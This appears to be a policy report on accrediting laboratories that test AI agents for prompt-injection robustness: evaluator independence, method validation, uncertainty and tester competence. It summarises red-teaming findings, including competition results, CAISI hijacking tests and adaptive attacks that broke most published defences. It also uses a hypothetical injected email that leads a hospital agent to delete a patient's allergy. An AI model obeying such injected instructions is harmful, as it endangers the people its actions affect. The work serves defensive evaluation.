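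In 2019, KOLAS, the South Korean accreditation body, accredited LG Electronics' own laboratory to measure software quality, and in 2020 it added functional safety, according to Kim in *LG Electronics SW Certified Testing Lab Conducts Functional Safety Tests*. The laboratory checks whether code follows the coding rules of the safety standard IEC 61508-3 and whether it contains errors or structural problems. More than 70 countries recognise the laboratory's reports under the international arrangement between accreditation bodies.

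An assessor visiting a developer's red team would first ask whom it reports to. If its head works for the executive responsible for launching the product, a bad result could delay that executive's launch. The assessor would also check whether the people attacking the agent had helped to build its defences. Pay is harder to deal with, because employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and a report that delays an important product could make everyone on the team poorer. The developer could reduce this risk by having an outsider approve the reports, but could hardly eliminate it.

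An internal team has some advantages. Its employer can give it months to work and full access to the model, the source code and the records of past incidents. The developer also has a reason to want honest results, since it would rather hear about a flaw from its own staff than from an attacker. But that reason is strongest when the report stays inside the company. Once the developer plans to show the report to customers or a regulator, it also benefits from a favorable result.

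How easily an assessor can detect bias depends largely on the kind of test. Two honest testers who check code against the same written rule should usually agree, so an assessor can catch a biased verdict by repeating the check. The result of an open-ended attack on an AI agent, however, depends on how long the tester persists and which ideas seem worth trying. A tester who would prefer the agent to pass may stop a little early without noticing, and the records will not show the attacks that were never tried.

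NVLAP accepts in-house laboratories for testing encryption algorithms, which fits this distinction because those laboratories use the government's test software. An accreditation body could similarly accredit a developer's red team to run a fixed set of attacks with automatic scoring. It would have much less basis to vouch for the team's open-ended attacks. Either way, the results would remain first-party in ISO's terms, and a scheme owner could still refuse them.

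### What the developer controls when it hires an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator doesn't report to the developer's managers, but it often depends on the developer for money, access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public. Developers can therefore greatly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone outside sees it.

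Several of these authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits or profit from them, including UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. But industry documents support their description. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, sets out its members' practices for using outside assessors "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when to use them. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* announces an agreement between Scale, a company that evaluates AI models, and the US government's AI Safety Institute. Developers who test with Scale can choose whether to share the results with the institute.

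A developer that controls a laboratory's access to a system can influence the whole test. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the access an evaluator gets shapes its entire method. For example, if the developer provides the hospital's agent without its record-editing tool, the laboratory can test whether the model repeats a malicious instruction, but not whether it would delete an allergy from a patient's record.

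The table lists the main threats to an evaluator's impartiality, and how much of each an assessor could expect to see.

| Threat | What an assessor could verify | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | Fee terms, and how much of the evaluator's income comes from that developer | Whether the evaluator softened a finding in the hope of more work |
| The developer grants or withholds access | What access the evaluator requested and received, and whether its report mentions any shortfall | Whether customers get the same model and filters as the evaluator did |
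| The developer sets the time allowed | The dates, the hours worked and any tests the evaluator dropped | What the evaluator would have found in another week |
| The developer reviews the report before publication | Drafts, written comments and the recorded reasons for changes | Requests by telephone, and findings the evaluator left out to avoid an argument |
| The developer and evaluator share investors | Shareholder lists, board seats and declared interests | Indirect holdings, and private conversations with a common investor |
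| Staff move between the two | Employment histories, waiting periods and who worked on which test | A tester's hope of a job with the developer |

Assessors cannot check some facts about a test, because an accreditation body has authority over the laboratory but not the developer. For example, an assessor can confirm that the laboratory asked which version of the model it was testing, but only someone with access to the developer's servers can confirm that the answer was true.

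Accreditation can also help keep bad results private. Both ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17020 treat a client's results as confidential unless the client publishes them or agrees to their release. Suppose a developer orders three tests from three accredited laboratories and publishes only the best result. Even if each laboratory followed clause 4.1, the hospital would get a false impression of the agent. To prevent this, an evaluator needs a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds.

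### AEF-1 and evaluators' own terms

Some evaluators have started to publish the terms they work under. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that evaluate AI systems. The invitation to its public launch, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations and listed speakers from Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI.

The forum's standard is called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, helped write it and has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio doesn't test agents for prompt injection, but it faces most of the same conflicts of interest as laboratories that do. It has assessed several of OpenAI's models before their release, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

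SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts money that depends on the results. It also refuses to give developers financial or organisational control over its work. It requests access to versions of the model close to the one customers will get, as well as versions without safety filters. If it considers the access inadequate, it says so in its public report.

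SecureBio's rules on reports are the most useful for an assessor. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, but developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information. SecureBio may then remove that information, along with anything that could help someone cause harm. Developers have no authority to remove a result because it makes the model look bad. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. In the hospital example, the rule against removing unfavorable results would probably have kept the 24% success rate of one email in the report, unless the developer persuaded the evaluator that the figure was a trade secret.

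An evaluator with terms like these would have much of the evidence that clause 4.1 calls for, and an assessor could compare its promises with its contracts and drafts. But SecureBio keeps some discretion over whether a result becomes public, because it says it will publish its own reports "when necessary and helpful". Its claim to follow AEF-1 is also a weakness, because it is only a declaration in ISO's sense, under a standard that evaluators wrote for their own work.

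Brundage and colleagues recommend stricter rules, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The same concern has arisen about vendors choosing Common Criteria laboratories. They call for an oversight body for auditors and for urgent work on other ways to pay them. Pollution auditing offers some evidence on what a different payment system can achieve.

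### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

The system already had safeguards against dishonest or incompetent auditors. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably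 skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half of them at random for a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
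- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

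Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as above the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the factories just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points.

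Under the new system, that gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Perhaps the most important finding is that audit firms working under both systems at once reported higher pollution readings at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. There were 15 such firms in the second year. They evidently knew how to do an honest audit but had little reason to under the old system. Factories also responded to the new system, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up.

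### How far the result applies to AI laboratories

The experiment shows that certification and written rules may do little when the customer chooses and pays the auditor, so accreditation alone may not be enough to make AI evaluators impartial. It does not measure how often AI evaluators slant their reports. The Gujarat auditors were competing on price for work that the regulator barely reviewed, while evaluators such as SecureBio publish under their own names and would lose much of their value to developers if the public stopped believing them.

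Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. They tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. For example, back-checks would do little to deter lenient auditing if factories could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. Random assignment would fail if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements. An AI scheme that copied only one part might therefore achieve much less.

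Part of the back-check method would be easy to copy. A second laboratory could send the same 20 emails to a preserved copy of the hospital's agent and count the altered records. If the first laboratory reported 12 successes in 1,000 runs and the second found 60, the first would have to explain the difference. This would catch invented or missing results, but not a laboratory that chose weak emails to please the developer, because the second laboratory would send the same weak emails.

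To catch that, the second laboratory would have to design its own attacks. But if it broke into the agent more often than the first, it might just be more skilled. Back-checkers measured the same chemicals at the same outlets as the pollution auditors, using the same procedures, so a large difference was good evidence of a false report. Attack tests don't yet have such a reliable basis for comparison, which would make it hard to link pay to accuracy. Paying laboratories for every successful attack would only encourage them to exaggerate.

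The experiment's use of surprise is also worth copying. The Gujarat factories knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI developer likewise knows which account belongs to the laboratory and could apply stricter filters to it. Once an agent is on sale, a back-checker could buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat some of the tests without telling the developer. This wouldn't work before release, when only the developer can provide the model.

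AI developers would resist random assignment more than factories would. A factory has to let an auditor sample its chimney, but an AI developer may have to show the laboratory an unreleased model and trade secrets. It could reasonably object to a laboratory that also advises a rival. There are also fewer laboratories, and not all can test every kind of agent. It might be more practical to assign qualified laboratories in rotation and let the developer refuse one only if it states a reason.

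Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a form of central payment in which leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founders together and provide the first money. An evaluator would then no longer depend on the developer whose model it was testing, but it would still depend on developers as a group unless someone else decided who got the work. In Gujarat, the researchers chose the auditors and the factories had no say.

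The Gujarat regulator could also force factories to take part. This may be the hardest feature to reproduce, because a developer that volunteers for a test can withdraw if it dislikes the laboratory it gets. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and it had disconnected about a tenth of the factories in the study at least once during the previous year. Even so, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group failed to submit an audit in any given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

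Large customers could apply some of that pressure without a regulator. A group of hospitals could pay into its own fund, let the fund's managers choose the laboratory, and buy only agents whose developers accept that laboratory and allow it to publish its results. The developer would still control access to the model, but it would no longer choose or pay the laboratory.

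## Whether the test method is valid

An honest laboratory can still report a misleading figure if its method is poor. Suppose the firm that tested the hospital's agent has no ties to any developer and publishes everything it finds. The attack success rate it reports, 1.2%, still depends on which 20 emails it wrote, how often it sent them and what it counted as a success. ISO/IEC 17025 governs these choices in clauses 7.2 (methods), 7.6 (measurement uncertainty) and 7.8 (reports).

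### What clauses 7.2, 7.6 and 7.8 require

Clause 7.2 requires a laboratory to use suitable methods. The standard recommends published methods, such as those from standards bodies or scientific journals, but a laboratory may also write its own. The laboratory must then prove different things depending on where the method came from.

A laboratory that uses a standard method as intended only has to verify the method by showing that it can perform it properly. If the laboratory wrote the method, changed it or uses it outside its intended scope, it has to validate the method by showing evidence that the method is fit for its intended use. It can do this by trying the method on items with known properties, varying the conditions to see how much the result changes, or comparing the results with those of another method or laboratory. It has to validate the method again after any change that could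 affect the validation.

The hospital's firm wrote its own test emails, so they need to be validated. An assessor would want evidence that these 20 emails distinguish a robust agent from a weak one. As a first check, the firm could send them to an agent with no defences. If that agent resisted every email, a low score for the hospital's agent would be very weak evidence that it is robust.

Clause 7.6 requires the laboratory to identify what makes its results uncertain and to evaluate the effect. Measurement uncertainty is the stated range within which the true value can reasonably lie. If the nature of a test rules out a rigorous calculation, the laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from theory or from its experience with the method.

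Clause 7.8 requires the report to identify the method, the item and the date, and to state any departure from the method. The report must also give the test conditions where a reader needs them to interpret the result, and the uncertainty where it affects how the customer can use the result. If the report states that a product meets a requirement, it must include the decision rule, which sets out how the laboratory accounted for uncertainty when deciding between pass and fail.

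### Defining the quantity to measure

Before the hospital's firm can calculate uncertainty, it has to define the quantity it is measuring. "The attack success rate" is too vague, because the same tests can produce several different rates.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition that shows how large the differences can be. Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security competitions, invited people to attack agents built on 13 models, most of which their developers have since replaced. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, usually, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

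The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts. They could see the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for scoring, and they submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, so a laboratory that divided by submissions would report a rate four times as high from the same data.

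Their results for individual models vary even more with the way of counting:

| Way of counting | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Success rate of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model on all three counts, but a hospital would react very differently to "0.5%" and "35%". The first figure describes a typical attempt by a mixed group of participants. The hospital wants to know whether a persistent attacker would get through at all. The second figure is closer to that, but it rises with the number of attempts. The ranking can change too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, but two other models did worse when the researchers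 replayed the 2,679 attacks.

The configuration also affects the result. For most models, the organisers switched off "thinking", a mode in which a model works through a problem before it answers. When they replayed the attacks on Kimi K2, the success rate was 30% with thinking on and 35% with it off. If the hospital's agent will run with thinking on, a test with thinking off tests a different item. In some scenarios, another language model simulated the responses of the agent's tools, so the test environment could also vary between runs.

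### Who or what scores the outcome

The competition used two automatic scorers. One was ordinary software that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The other was a language model that read the agent's final answer and scored it from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

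Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the software's check about 16% of the time, but only about half of those attacks also passed the second scorer, a language model. The higher figure may be more relevant to a hospital, which will probably not care much whether an agent that deleted a patient's allergy from the record also hid the deletion.

Scorers can also be wrong. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers can fool a scorer built on a language model in the same way they fool the model under test. For this reason, the researchers checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

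Even a small error rate matters when successes are rare. Suppose an attack works in 0.5% of runs, and the scorer catches all of these but also wrongly counts 1% of the harmless runs as successes. The laboratory will report about 1.5%, three times the true rate. To validate the scorer, the laboratory could have people judge a sample of runs without seeing the scorer's verdicts, then report how often the people and the scorer disagreed. For the hospital's agent, it could more simply check whether the allergy is still in the test database.

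### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the firm makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

If no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the true success rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. With only 30, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

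A low success rate per attempt can also add up to a large risk, because an attacker can easily send another email. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 1%, which 300 attempts without a success barely rule out, the chance over 50 attempts is still about 39%.

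The firm's actual result was 12 successes in 1,000 runs. If the runs had been independent, the 95% range for the true rate would be roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. They were not, so that range is much too narrow to use as the statement of uncertainty under clause 7.6.

### Why real attempts are not independent

All 12 successes came from one email, which worked in 24% of its 50 runs, while the other 19 never worked. If these are the true rates, the attack success rate of 1.2% is compatible with very different outcomes for three attackers who each send 50 emails. The first picks one of the 20 emails at random every time, which gives a 1.2% chance on each attempt and a 45% chance of at least one success. The second picks one email at random and sends it 50 times, and has about a 5% chance because only one of the 20 works. The third knows which email works and is almost certain to succeed, with a 94%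 chance after only ten attempts.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, found a similar effect. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI gave the agent ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces and hid malicious instructions in the data the agent read. One experiment used five malicious goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

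On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had been independent, with the same 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the average would have been nearly 100%. Some attacks evidently had little or no chance against some tasks, even when repeated, while others worked almost at once. CAISI also found large differences between the five goals, which the average doesn't show.

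Attempts can depend on one another in other ways. An attacker learns from each failure, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. A developer that notices a burst of hostile emails may block the sender, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. A laboratory that repeats a fixed email 50 times measures neither effect.

This dependence also widens the uncertainty. The range of 0.6% to 2.1% treats the firm's 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. But the firm has only 20 pieces of evidence about how well the hospital's agent resists emails of this kind, one for each email, and one of those emails worked. The 95% range for the share of such emails that work is about 0.1% to 25%. Even this range assumes the firm drew its emails at random from all the emails an attacker might write, which nobody can do.

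The same caution applies to the competition. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that call software tools, with a 95% range of 4.68% to 4.96%. That range appears to account only for the number of attempts, which was very large. But one participant contributed 63 successful attacks that were near-copies of a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, the result might have changed by more than the stated uncertainty. Clause 7.6 would require an accredited laboratory to consider how results vary with who does the testing, and the most direct way to measure this would be to have several teams test the same agent.

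### The same agent, new attacks

The choice of attacks probably matters more than the number of attempts. In the same set of tests, CAISI first ran the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, and the best one succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the tasks in one simulated workplace. On the remaining tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

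The agent had not changed between the two results. A laboratory could have followed the AgentDojo procedure perfectly, reported 11% with a correct statistical range, and still badly misled its customer. The test on held-out tasks is useful validation because it shows that the new attacks also worked on tasks other than those CAISI wrote them for. The attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's three other simulated workplaces.

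Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, so it is not limited to one model and one framework. (In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its own rules.) The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the defence responds and keeps revising the attack, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add protective wording to the agent's instructions had allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but they allowed more than 95% of the adaptive attacks. For a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

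These figures show that a low score against a fixed list is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. They don't predict how often ordinary attackers will succeed, because Nasr and colleagues had large computing budgets and chose the attack most likely to beat each defence. Their rates were also measured after a long search for a working attack, so they aren't directly comparable with a rate per email such as the hospital's 1.2%.

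A fixed list of attacks also loses value over time, partly because developers can train their models on it. Gray Swan gave the developers who took part in its competition the attacks on their own models so that they could improve those models. If one of the models later does well against the same attacks, its developer may have fixed the general weakness or only those examples. Clause 7.2 requires a laboratory to use the latest valid version of a method where it can, but that doesn't help if the latest version is out of date.

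A test's validity also depends on which model its attacks were developed against. The 44 attacks in the replayed set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A laboratory that developed its list by attacking a weak agent could therefore give a strong agent a perfect score without having tested it seriously. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same one-way pattern and recommends competitions because people can adapt their attacks to each target.

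Gray Swan has dealt with attacks becoming outdated by repeating the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the organisers continually added participants' attacks to public benchmarks.

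Using fresh attacks in each round makes scores hard to compare over time. If an agent scores 2% in April and 4% in August, it may have become weaker or the attacks may have become stronger. A laboratory could separate the two effects by testing the same unchanged reference agent in every round. If the reference agent's score also doubled, the attacks had probably improved. Chemists use reference materials in much the same way. This would work only as long as the laboratory could still run the old model, and a developer that offers its models only through its own servers can withdraw them.

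### PASS, FAIL and INCONCLUSIVE

Many customers will want a verdict rather than a percentage. Suppose the hospital requires a success rate below 1% and the firm makes 300 independent attempts. A sensible rule would be to report PASS if the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, FAIL if it can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 1%, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

Under this rule, the agent passes with no successful attacks and fails with seven or more. A result of one to six is inconclusive. More attempts would make it easier to reach a verdict, and with 3,000 attempts the agent could pass despite 20 successful attacks.

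The firm's 12 successes in 1,000 runs would be INCONCLUSIVE, even though 1.2% is above the limit. But if the hospital had required that no single email work more than 1% of the time, the agent would clearly fail, because one email succeeded in 12 of 50 runs. The firm and the hospital therefore have to agree on the quantity to measure and the decision rule before the test, as clause 7.1.3 requires for the rule. Otherwise, either side could choose the version it preferred after the test.

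In *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories*, Gatri and colleagues (2026) studied such verdicts at one accredited cybersecurity laboratory in Tunisia. They compared the draft and reviewed versions of an assessment based on ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for internet-connected consumer devices. The assessment had 68 groups of tests, 41 of which applied to the product.

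In the draft, 40 of the 41 verdicts were INCONCLUSIVE and one was FAIL. After the review, 38 were PASS, two were INCONCLUSIVE and one was FAIL. Gatri and colleagues attribute the change mainly to better evidence records and clearer decision rules, not to additional tests. The reviewers also corrected mistakes. They changed the original FAIL to a PASS, and they changed an INCONCLUSIVE verdict to a FAIL because the laboratory had treated a mandatory requirement as one the product did not claim to meet.

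The two remaining INCONCLUSIVE verdicts suggest that the laboratory did not force every answer into PASS or FAIL, which may be the most reassuring part of the result. But the study shows only that the verdicts became more definite. Nobody independently repeated the tests to check whether the 38 passes were correct, and a laboratory under pressure from a customer could produce the same change by lowering its standard of evidence. Gatri also founded the company that runs the laboratory and did the initial coding of its records. The study covers a single case, and Gatri and colleagues say that their results may not apply to other laboratories.

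The account of the laboratory's own assessment shows what assessors notice. The laboratory's report templates referred to measurement uncertainty, although its tests gave only PASS or FAIL, with no numerical result. Its customers filled in checklists that amounted to declaring their own products compliant, but the assessors wanted a statement from the laboratory itself. The laboratory had also reissued a report under the original number, so a reader could not easily tell which version was current.

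Developers update AI agents often, so a hospital with an old report needs to know whether the laboratory has replaced it and which version of the agent each report covers. Leaving out this information would be a serious fault. Failing to state the uncertainty of a result would be less common, because repeated attacks produce a rate, and laboratories know how to state the uncertainty of a rate. But the usual calculation leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of attacks.

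### Open-ended red teaming as an accredited method

A fixed list of attacks misses some that an inventive person would find, so most serious security tests of agents will include open-ended red teaming, in which experts try whatever seems promising. This method seems hard to accredit at first, because two teams will try different attacks on the same agent, and the same team might find something on one day that it would have missed on another.

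One answer is to accredit the procedure rather than the finding. Without scripting the attacks, a written procedure can specify the team's qualifications, hours and access, the kinds of attack it must at least consider, when it may stop, and how it records each attempt. An assessor could then check whether the team followed the procedure. A hospital would know that "no successful attacks" meant two qualified people had worked for two weeks with full access, rather than a trainee for an afternoon.

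The procedure can also require the team to confirm what it finds. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A team that finds a promising attack should therefore run it again, perhaps 50 times, and leave out the first result when calculating the success rate. Otherwise it will overstate the risk, because it selected the attack for having worked once.

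With this step, accreditation works well for positive findings, because a second laboratory can check a successful attack email by sending it again. It doesn't matter whether the first team found the email through a careful procedure or a lucky guess.

A negative finding can be wrong even when the team followed a sound procedure. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases on a selection of the defences they tested, while the human participants in their competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A laboratory that ran only the search could have documented every step and still missed almost a third of the weaknesses.

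More time would not necessarily settle the matter either. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was little sign that participants were running out of successful attacks, and any stopping point would have been arbitrary. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test cannot prove a defence robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

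A laboratory could reduce this problem by measuring how often its procedure misses flaws. It could build test agents with deliberate weaknesses and have a team test them without knowing where the weaknesses are. If the team found 17 of 20, the laboratory could report a detection rate of 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. An assessor could examine this result as validation evidence for an open-ended method. But the laboratory can only plant weaknesses that someone has already thought of. Its detection rate for a new kind of attack could be lower by a large and unknown amount.

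Accreditation bodies could instead treat open-ended red teaming as inspection, which allows for professional judgement. But changing the label would not make the experts more likely to find a flaw, and buyers might not notice the difference between an accredited test and an accredited inspection.

The case for accrediting the procedure seems good as long as the report states the result narrowly. The report should give the team's effort, its access and the detection rate, if there is one, and say that the team found no successful attack under those conditions, not that the agent resists prompt injection. The objection about missed flaws is an objection to that broader claim, which no laboratory can support, accredited or not.

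### How far the method standards have got

A laboratory could avoid much of this validation work if it could adopt a standard method, because it would then only have to verify that it performs the method properly. South Korean laboratories have accreditations based on ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers how well models classify data, but no equivalent standard exists yet for attacks on agents.

The closest work is in the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI systems. ISO and IEC published the general part, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on 3 November 2025, according to ETRI, the South Korean research institute that led its development. The specification adapts existing software testing standards to AI and covers adversarial testing, in which testers use deceptive inputs to make a model malfunction. ETRI describes it as a foundation for more specific standards.

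Two of these matter most here. ISO/IEC 42119-7 will define terms, procedures and methods for AI red teaming. Work on it began in March 2025, and the target date is December 2027. ISO/IEC 42119-8 is about generative AI. In April 2026, Singapore put it forward as a standard for benchmarking and red teaming that would make results easier to reproduce and compare, as IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced. (IMDA and EnterpriseSG are the Singaporean government agencies behind the proposal.)

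ETRI describes 42119-8 as covering "text-to-text" systems, such as chatbots. If the final standard keeps that scope, it may not cover the hospital's main concern, because the harm there is a change to a database rather than text output. A laboratory that applied the standard to an agent would be using it outside its intended scope and would have to validate it again under clause 7.2.

In the United States, CAISI has improved the available tests but has not turned them into a standard method. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding new scenarios, such as the theft of a user's files, and then published the improved version. Those bugs show that even a widely used test needs checking before a laboratory relies on it. On 8 January 2026, a year after the hijacking tests, CAISI (2026) asked the public for information on how to measure and improve the security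 of AI agents, so NIST was still collecting methods then.

Britain has instead given the work to its national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). NPL announced on 29 January 2026 that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and should run from April 2026 to March 2030, according to Find a Tender, the British government's procurement service. A later notice on Find a Tender (2026) describes a research programme on evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable AI systems. The centre will also help companies develop assurance products.

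The centre's aims match the gaps in prompt-injection testing quite closely. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the page for an event on 10 November 2026, mentions methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying uncertainty. The programme includes two talks on measurement protocols. Hoffmann, who heads the centre, also argues in *Getting the Measure of AI* for measuring the effects of whole systems instead of the performance of models alone. This approach would favour counting altered patient records over counting suspicious sentences.

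None of these plans provides a method for testing agents against prompt injection, and NPL's descriptions of the centre cover AI systems in general. If 42119-7 stays on schedule, laboratories will have to validate their own red-teaming methods until at least the end of 2027.

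## Whether the laboratory is competent to run the tests

A good method can still produce a wrong figure if the testers make mistakes or the test environment doesn't work as they expect. ISO/IEC 17025 covers staff in clause 6.2 and facilities in clause 6.3, and an assessor can examine both during a visit. Clause 7.7 also requires a laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. Several laboratories then have to test the same item, which is hard to arrange when the item is an AI agent.

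### Staff

A three-part standard, ISO/IEC 19896, already covers the competence of security testers. ISO/IEC (2024), a draft of the first part, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Testers need to know the relevant standard and methods, how products of that kind work, and where they are typically weak. They also need skills such as adapting a method, building a test environment, and repeating an archived test with the same result. A tester who knows enough to explain prompt injection, for example, would also have to write an email that hijacks an agent to show the skill.

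The draft describes three levels of competence. At level 1, people work under supervision. At level 2, they can do some of the work alone, and at level 3 they can use every method the project needs and supervise others. The laboratory must write down what each job requires, record each person's competence and continue to monitor their work. An assessor could therefore pick one test report, find out who did each step, and ask what evidence the laboratory had that each person was ready to do it.

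The other two parts cover particular kinds of tester. ISO/IEC (2026) applies to people who test cryptographic modules and includes a model log for recording their work. ISO/IEC (2025) applies to Common Criteria evaluators. It explains that they design some tests for the individual product, so comparable results depend on each evaluator's competence. Results depend even more on competence when a team writes its own attacks on an AI agent.

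The new editions no longer treat experience, education and effectiveness as separate elements of competence, although the part on cryptographic modules still has a section on tertiary education. The change would suit agent testing, where few people have long experience and a degree proves little about whether someone can attack an agent. But it makes the assessor's job harder, because testing a skill in practice takes longer than checking a diploma.

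None of the three parts covers AI agents. An equivalent would need at least the following:

| What the tester must know or be able to do | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|
| Understand how an agent combines instructions, outside text and tools | Show the tester a recorded run and ask where the agent went wrong |
| Adapt attacks to an unfamiliar target | Set a time limit and provide an agent with planted weaknesses |
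| Calculate a success rate and its uncertainty | Provide data in which one email caused every success |
| Score runs consistently | Compare the tester's verdicts on 50 recorded runs with an expert panel's |
| Build simulated tools that behave like real ones | Check that an agent can complete ordinary tasks with them |
| Keep the agent inside the test environment | Watch the tester confirm that the environment is isolated, then stop a run |

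These skills would need regular checks, because a tester who could break into the agents of two years ago may be unable to break into current ones. The log could record which model each tester last attacked successfully, and when.

Not every laboratory would need the whole list. The international network of AI safety institutes expects new third-party evaluators to start with automated tests, and its guidance, NAAIMES (2026), is for evaluators who use existing tests. A laboratory that runs such tests could manage with less inventive attackers, but it would still have to understand its scores and contain the agent. For open-ended red teaming, an accreditation body could reasonably require each team to include a level 3 attacker.

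### Agreement with other laboratories

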